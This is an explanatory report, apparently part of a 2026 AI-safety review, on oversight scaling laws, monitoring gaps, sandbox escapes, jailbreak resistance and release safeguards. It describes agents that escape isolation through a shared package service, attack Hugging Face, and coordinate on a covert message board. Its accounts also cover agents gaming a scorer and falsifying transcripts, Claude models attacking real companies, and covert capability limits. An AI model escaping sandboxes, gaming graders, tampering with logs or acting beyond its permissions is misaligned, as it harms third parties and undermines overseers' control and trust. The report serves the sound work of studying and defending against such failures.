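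"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, to score the overseer (the Guard) and the system trying to evade it (the Houdini). If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H in a particular game, the Guard's expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven. The paper measures general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and fits lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability.

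From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without giving itself away | Identify it through discussion and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
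| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a working program | Notice that the program is suspicious | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is higher than the other three, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four figures fall further as the gap grows.

The estimates already assume the best number of steps in what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. More steps make each gap in ability smaller, but every step has to succeed, and four steps that each work 90% of the time will all succeed only 66% of the time. Nesting helps a lot in games that favour the Guard. In games that favour the Houdini even when the two are equally able, the calculation suggests that a single step is usually best.

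The fitted lines are also somewhat encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the Guard and made little difference to the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, but mostly because stronger Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis. The result of oversight therefore depends on the task as well as the gap in ability, and developers can try to arrange the work so that checking is easier than cheating.

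The percentages deserve little weight as forecasts. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and pretending to escape in a story is far easier than escaping. A real agent may not try to defeat its monitor at all. But a real attack could also involve many files and be harder to spot than anything in the games. A fixed monitor generally protects less as an agent trying to get past it becomes more capable, and this trend is more believable than its measured size.

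Engels and colleagues also show how small risks accumulate. If oversight of each new system fails with probability p, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n systems is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to half after about 69 systems if p is 1%, and after about seven if p is 10%.

### Unmonitored work inside the companies

These measures help only when an agent is monitored, and for part of 2026 some of the riskiest uses were not. OpenAI's March system covered its standard internal deployments, which are separate from testing and training. Developers sometimes switch protections off during a test to see what a model can do. According to Gioino, Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during testing, while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI's monitoring also failed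 to flag its agents' behaviour in the break-in at Hugging Face.

METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of agents' traffic through one of OpenAI's internal programming interfaces was eligible for monitoring, though not necessarily examined. This range is very uncertain and covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the estimate, along with a figure of 99.2% for Codex, the company's coding agent. If harmful actions were spread evenly across traffic, even a flawless monitor would miss about 6% to 25% of those on the internal interface.

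*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, found after three weeks of testing with deep access. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, though the testers haven't verified the fixes.

OpenAI reported larger changes during 2026:

- By 20 July it had paused and then partly restored internal access to a model built for long tasks, which had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. Before restoring access, it added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains.
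- In August OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, during which it extended its monitoring and strengthened its training environments.
- By September it was monitoring all use of tools by Astra inside the company, and it paused any work that didn't comply. It also began monitoring tool use by outside customers, at what it calls a significant cost in computing.
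- By December it was monitoring models during training as well as during internal use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026).

By the company's account, these changes close much of the gap in coverage. Several came only after an agent had done something unexpected, and the company chose which models they apply to and when they began. An outsider can't confirm the coverage from a model's public behaviour. Rein and Kaufman needed access to OpenAI's internal code and monitor settings, and interviews with about a dozen of its staff, to estimate coverage for a single date.

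## What did the July 2026 escape at OpenAI show about isolation?

If a monitor misses a harmful step, isolation should still limit the damage, because an agent can't attack a system it can't reach. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and its reasoning monitors did not cover the test. The sandbox clearly failed, but it's harder to say whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the break-in, because the evidence comes from tests that OpenAI ran afterwards.

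### A sandbox with a shared service

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its public products. It also let some agents reason for much longer than customers' agents can.

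Each agent had its own virtual computer in the cloud, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared service that stored software packages and could download new ones. The drawback was that every agent could reach the same service, which was connected to the internet.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

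The problem began during training, two months before the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. An internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

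On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weakness it had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

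By 8 July agents had regained internet access through a different weakness, and they soon had a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used credentials like these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy private source code.

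Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed that week for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined it.

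Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that AI agents had run from start to finish, but the company didn't yet know whose agents they were. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. The filters hindered only the defenders, because the attacking agents ran without such filters.

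On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert, about unusual activity inside its network, came on 19 July. That day, agents running on another research model regained administrator control of the package service with secret keys that earlier agents had left there, then took over a research cluster.

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its investigators had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Axios,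 2026).

### Why the agents kept going

Many of the 898 tasks had no known solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board and join in.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early coverage, including an article in Fortune (2026), described the attack as mainly a search for answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

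Training had rewarded similar cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made it more likely to do similar things again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over a training run that contributed to the research model.

An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the link. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training.

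OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks they carried this habit over to unofficial channels. One agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued without them.

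The warnings also didn't reach the leaders who handled the outage in early July. These leaders didn't know about the message board that an internal team had seen in May, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signs, and OpenAI agrees that it should have responded earlier to some of them. It has since set clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

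### A weak sandbox or a strong intruder?

On the most direct reading, isolation failed against a capable system that was only trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". So a model doesn't need hostile aims to escape a sandbox and do damage. After OpenAI closed one way out, agents used a previously unknown flaw to find another within about two days of the rebuild. A sandbox that is secure only against known flaws gives little protection from agents that are good at finding new ones, and finding flaws was one of the skills OpenAI wanted to test.

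Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, attributes the escape to an ordinary design failure. OpenAI isolated the agents but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that someone will eventually break their sandbox, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. One episode supports this view. On 9 July an agent broke out of its container and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It got out only by going through the package service.

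Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Both critics have a point, since the gap in the sandbox was ordinary, but few human intruders have hundreds of helpers who share their discoveries as they go. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together, the agents achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

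Stricter isolation would have made the escape much harder. OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment and now puts two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work, so that breaking one layer isn't enough to escape. But these controls make agents harder to use and to test realistically.

### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

The more optimistic reading is that OpenAI had good enough tools but didn't apply them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives three findings in support:

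- With the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x".
- OpenAI's auto-review system, in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.
- The reasoning monitors that OpenAI was running by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

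Measuring the models' full ability was a good reason to leave the filters off, but not to go without monitoring, since reading an agent's reasoning doesn't stop it from doing its best.

The claim about the monitors depends heavily on hindsight. OpenAI tested the system it deployed after the incident, when its engineers knew what to look for. For its review of past training, it had also made its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in the attack. A monitor improved in this way will do well on a replay, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a different attack or how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary work. A more convincing test would use the monitor as it stood in early July. The agents also wrote quite openly about what they were doing, whereas newer models such as Astra may reveal less.

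Even a well-timed alarm helps only if people act on it. The people who received the 27 June alert identified the message board but let the run continue, and they might have done the same if paged in July. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected responders to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which makes a useful response more likely. Agents reached the internet about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so an alarm one day before the break-in could have protected Hugging Face but come too late to keep the agents in the sandbox.

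The hundredfold figure comes from experiments that OpenAI's technical report calls preliminary. Even if it's right, it may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. In an invented example where 2% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would lower the expected number of attackers from 400 to four. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one attacker would still be 1 − 0.9998^20,000, or about 98%. Four agents would probably achieve far less than 400 that pool their work, so the reduction would still be valuable. But a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

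It is unclear why the production settings made so much difference. The instructions for ExploitGym already told agents to use only the intended flaw, but many looked for ways around this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, so outsiders can't compare it with the production instructions. Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle the question either, because the terms they agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

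The investigators did find a possible problem for monitoring, which is that agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the falsifications they noticed were small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors use a different record.

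OpenAI could probably have caught this attack with tools it already had or was close to having. There is much less reason to think the same tools would reliably stop a different attack, especially if the agents hid their plans.

### Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review uncovered the break-ins by Claude models at three organisations, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described on 30 July. A few days later, AISI's *Incident Report* described agents that had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a hacking test.

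| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Through flaws in a shared service | Through a connection left open by mistake at a testing partner | With the testers' permission |
| Scale | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Most serious action | Taking control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Getting into a company's database and copying credentials | Trying to plant harmful code in public software |
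| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | AISI, about three days after the activity began |

In Anthropic's cases, Claude didn't have to defeat the isolation, because nobody had closed the internet connection. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so it initially assumed that real companies' systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but again concluded that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped.

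Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models, and admitted it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI stopped every run within an hour after its security team noticed unusual traffic, but it had no monitor designed for watching the test in real time.

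All three organisations were testing hacking skills with some safeguards off, so these incidents don't show how often a customer's agent would behave this way. Testing is unusually risky because it combines weaker safeguards with hard tasks and many runs. Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects escape attempts and blocks them before the command runs. Before the real test, Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that each task has a solution and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

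Some evidence suggests that better sandboxes can contain models. Anthropic searched recent test runs inside its own sandbox and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

Sandbox problems continued after the July escape. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that a security startup had found a flaw in a widely used commercial sandbox that could let agents leak data. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that another of OpenAI's internal models had tried to get past its sandbox's limits and reach the internet.

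## Do release safeguards limit AI or make stronger AI releasable?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the filters that OpenAI puts on its public products. Those products also have several other safeguards, and the best safeguards have become much harder to defeat. They probably stop most people who try to misuse a model, but they also affect which models a company is willing to release. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new model from the public because of its hacking ability. About two months later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with new safeguards.

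### Around a released model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network. The company may reserve some abilities for customers whose identity and work it has checked. For everyone else, a classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden) screens the request and can block it before the model replies. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. If the model answers, another classifier screens the answer as it appears and can cut it off.

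The company can search many conversations afterwards for patterns, which may reveal an attack that someone split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic decided in June 2026 to keep all traffic on its most powerful models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days for this purpose.

A classifier can also trigger a milder response than a refusal. When one flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic released that month, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive for users, so the company can flag more requests.

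*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses that freedom. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and calls these requests a safety margin. Someone who finds a small weakness in the classifiers will then usually get answers only to requests in that margin.

Staged access gives different customers the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but the public gets Fable, while selected security teams get Mythos, which doesn't have the hacking restrictions. Anthropic also planned a version for some biologists that would lift the biology restrictions and keep the hacking ones. The company therefore doesn't need one set of restrictions that suits both virologists and the general public, but it has to decide whom to trust, and anyone who steals a trusted account also gets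 the wider access.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is harmful and which is permissible. Anthropic uses the rules to generate many artificial examples and trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, it can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain without waiting to collect real attacks. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for requests and another for answers.

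A classifier that reads answers in isolation can miss harmful ones. For example, a list of quantities and temperatures could be for a cake or an explosive, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore uses a classifier that reads the answer in its full context.

To save computing, lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier, much as in OpenAI's internal monitoring. To use invented numbers, if the light classifier needs 1% as much computing as the heavy one and passes on 1.5% of exchanges, the two together use on average 2.5% of the computing needed to run the heavy one every time. Perez and Sharma also added linear probes, a simple kind of activation probe. Together, the changes cut computing to a fortieth of what their heavy classifier needed on its own.

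The drawback of this saving is that a dangerous exchange the light classifier misses never reaches the heavy one. The theorems about weak filters give some reason to expect such misses, but they don't cover the probes.

Testers attacked the finished system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack obtained answers to all eight harmful test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gave. The system refused only 0.05% of production traffic. This is a strong result, but someone with a particular plan may need only one good answer, and the test would count an attack that obtained six as a failed attack.

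### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best outside measurements come from AISI, whose experts pose as attackers and time how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked the earlier system's help with biological misuse. Getting the same help from the later system took over seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

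Both attacks eventually succeeded, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for other subjects, and basic, widely available ones still worked on some recent systems. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That test involved a different subject and system, so it doesn't mean that progress stopped.

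Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a curious amateur, but a criminal group with a skilled member can do the work in a day. The time is also spent once per attack, not once per question, because a universal jailbreak can be reused until the company notices and repairs the weakness. The figure is therefore of little use for estimating how much harm gets through unless we also know how fast the company reacts. AISI also cautions that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

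Fable 5 seems to take even more effort to jailbreak. According to Anthropic, outside hackers offered rewards for finding weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours on it before launch without producing a universal jailbreak. One testing partner sent it direct requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. Anthropic also reports that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

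Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants the remaining ones to be slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a more modest aim than keeping an ability away from everyone, and the evidence suggests that a company can achieve it, at least if it keeps its model weights private and invests heavily.

### The arithmetic of layers

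Suppose a service has three layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, a harmful request gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Suppose that 2% of harmful requests share a feature that defeats all three layers, perhaps because the company trained them on similar examples. If the other 98% still get through at a rate of 0.1%, the total rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the earlier rate, although each layer on its own is about as effective as before.

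A fourth layer with the same blind spot would only bring the total down to about 2.0%, while halving the blind spot would bring it down to 1.1%. So once a service has a few layers, its developer gains more by making them different than by adding another of the same kind. Account checks are useful partly because they use information about who is asking, which a classifier can't get from the text.

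Attackers can also keep trying. If each try has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker needs about 690 independent tries for an even chance of success. If each blocked try also carries a 5% risk that the company closes the account, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing it, and would need about 50 accounts on average to succeed once. That's possible, but it takes effort and creates a pattern the company can look for. A universal jailbreak avoids most of this effort because it works nearly every time, which is why testers concentrate on finding one.

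### Limiting power by ordinary means

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for limits. They argue that AI's effects depend on its power rather than its intelligence, and that people can limit that power with methods already used in other kinds of engineering and in management. These include audits, fail-safes, and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

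An agent that pays a company's invoices needs to read invoices and prepare payments, but it doesn't need permission to add suppliers or raise its own spending limit. The bank can require a human signature for any payment above a fixed sum, and an auditor can compare payments with deliveries each month. If the link to the approval system breaks, a fail-safe stops all payments until someone repairs it. A much cleverer agent would face the same limits, and nobody has to understand how it thinks to enforce them.

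Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, whereas an email provider can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers. This is a good criticism of relying on classifiers alone, but it is weaker where no such provider would see the harm, as might happen with a biological weapon.

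A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the separation of power from intelligence. The most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they hire clever people, so their power still depends on other people's intelligence. An AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. The reply also objects to the claim that AI is no more intelligent than people who use AI. Any improvement in the AI would also count as an improvement in the people using it, so the claim can hardly turn out false.

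The reply's main example is chess, where teams of a human and a computer were for some years stronger than computers alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed matters most. The reply's counterexamples are protein structures and mathematical proofs, where AI has done better than people for reasons other than speed. If the same thing happens in most work, a human supervisor may approve whatever the system proposes. The bank's payment limit would still hold, but an audit by someone who can't follow the work would be much less useful.

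The July escape is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents bypassed their access limits by breaking the software that enforced them, but some of the company's ordinary network controls held, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that plain engineering can achieve a lot.

A developer can't do most of this for its customers. It can apply a classifier to every user, but each company that buys access decides which passwords to give its agents. Wider permissions usually make an agent more useful, so thousands of customers have a reason to grant them.

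### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are the clearest public example of safeguards changing what a company will release. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer models with the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before the next launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards.

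On 9 June it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called it the company's first model of that class for general use. Fable cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Over the following months, Anthropic changed what the public could do with it several times:

| 2026 | Event | What it meant for the public |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes to selected organisations | No access |
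| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Access, but a weaker model handles hacking requests and most of biology and chemistry |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls | No access for anyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier | More false alarms in routine programming |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
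| September | Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5 as the newest version | About 60% fewer interruptions over hacking; users may look for software flaws |

The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of the safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

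Anthropic said the breach was minor because several weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The breach also led Anthropic to start working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Under the proposed scale, a jailbreak would be rated by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

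In September, Anthropic loosened the rule. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may now ask the model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. The change permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had elicited from Fable in June. There are good arguments for it, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them and weaker models could already help. But it was partly a response to customer complaints, not only an effort to make the classifier more accurate.

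The biology update is a different case. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked, including many about things like symptoms or lab results. Anthropic rewrote the rules in more detail, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses. Blocking fewer questions from patients doesn't necessarily make a filter weaker against anyone else. Counting only how often a safeguard intervenes would miss the difference between these two updates.

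Customers also had an effect at launch. Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company retreated from this policy the day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### Safeguards as permission

Whether Fable 5's safeguards limited AI depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have released the same model anyway, the safeguards prevented a great deal of misuse. If it would have withheld the model, the safeguards made it available to the public, including some people with bad intentions.

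Anthropic's own statements suggest that safeguards make stronger AI releasable, at least for a while. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that without the very broad biology filter, general access would have come weeks or months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) similarly describes the safeguards as what "allows us to make it available to all users". The company presents earlier access as a benefit, and for most users it is, but it also means that the work on safeguards ended a period of restraint sooner.

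The objection applies beyond one launch. A release brings in money that can pay for training the next model, and it gives competitors a reason to hurry. A company that trusts its classifiers may also accept a more dangerous model behind them, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If the classifiers turn out to share a weakness, the model they fail to contain will be stronger.

Misuse classifiers also address only part of the danger. They screen for harmful requests from customers, but no customer had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A developer that has solved its misuse problem may feel ready to release a system, or to build the next one, even though it knows much less about how the system behaves when it works alone. Anthropic did not rely on classifiers alone for Fable 5. It also tested the model's alignment before launch and reported low levels of misbehaviour.

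Anthropic's restraint in April was only partial, because selected organisations were using Mythos Preview. The model could break into software before the new safeguards were added. The safeguards kept that ability with approved users and changed who could use the model's other abilities. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns how quickly increasingly capable general systems reach the public than when it concerns the most dangerous skills.

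### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company might also mistake progress in ability for progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" in a paper of that name. They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability, and found that many of the scores correlated closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work, and still use its score on such a benchmark to announce a safer product.

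A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers, its users are better off. But a higher score doesn't show that safety is keeping up with capability, because the score would rise with capability anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted safety research to focus on goals that can be separated from general progress.

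A model's resistance to attack appears to depend only weakly on its general ability. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. These scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

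This counts in favour of the classifiers, since a good result on a jailbreak test is evidence of safety work and not just of a bigger model. It also means safeguards won't improve automatically as models get better. A company has to keep paying for them, and AISI found large differences in how well companies had defended models released at about the same time.

### More use, less harm per use

The best reply to the objection is that a widely used model with strong safeguards may cause less total harm than a weaker model with poor ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers make 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse an older model, and 20% succeed, each causing one unit of harm. A newer model lets through only 2.1% of attempts, but each success does five times as much harm. With the same number of attempts, total harm falls from 2,000 units to 1,050. If the newer model attracts twice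 as many attempts, its safeguards no longer make up for its greater capability, and total harm rises to 2,100 units.

Public release also lets small hospitals and volunteer programmers use the model to improve their software, and Project Glasswing would probably never have reached most of them. But the organisations selected for the project maintain much of the most important software, so restricted access had already provided a large part of the defensive benefit with much less exposure to attackers.

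Holding a model back also protects people only until someone else offers the same abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The safeguards on these open models hardly hindered the testers. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's tests within about five months of Mythos 5's release.

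AISI concludes from this that safeguards on the leading models can't prevent all misuse, but can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders an "adaptation buffer". This seems right, and it also applies to restraint by a single company. In both cases, the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. A few months are enough to repair many known software flaws, but not to replace a country's old hospital computers or build new vaccine factories.

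The most useful evidence on whether the safeguards reduce harm overall would be the number of serious attempts to misuse each model, the share that succeeded, and the damage that followed. This evidence would need to cover models released with strong safeguards, with weak ones, and only to selected users. Jailbreak times and refusal rates aren't enough to show whether overall harm fell. Investigators would also need to know what blocked attackers did next. The safeguards prevented harm if most attackers gave up, but mainly protected the company from blame if most switched to an open model that was nearly as good.

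Some of this evidence already exists in companies' records of flagged conversations and closed accounts. Successful misuse is harder to count because it may go unnoticed, and police or the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell which model an attacker used. To test the objection, outsiders would also need to know how the companies made their internal release decisions, including how long they would have delayed each model if its safeguards had not been ready.

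## Will a developer keep to limits it sets for itself?

Anthropic decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to release Fable 5. Developers have tried to bind themselves before such decisions come up, mainly with if-then commitments, and have kept some of them. OpenAI also stopped some of its training in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But Anthropic withdrew the most demanding commitment, to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, before ever having to act on it.

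### From a test result to a limit

A capability evaluation only measures a model, but a company can decide in advance how it will act on the result. For example, it can promise not to release a model that could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has strong misuse filters and better protection against theft. The company makes this promise before it has a finished model to sell, when it still has fairly little to lose by being cautious. The promise works as a limit only if tests can show whether a model has that capability, the company can build the protections, and it doesn't rewrite the promise once it applies.

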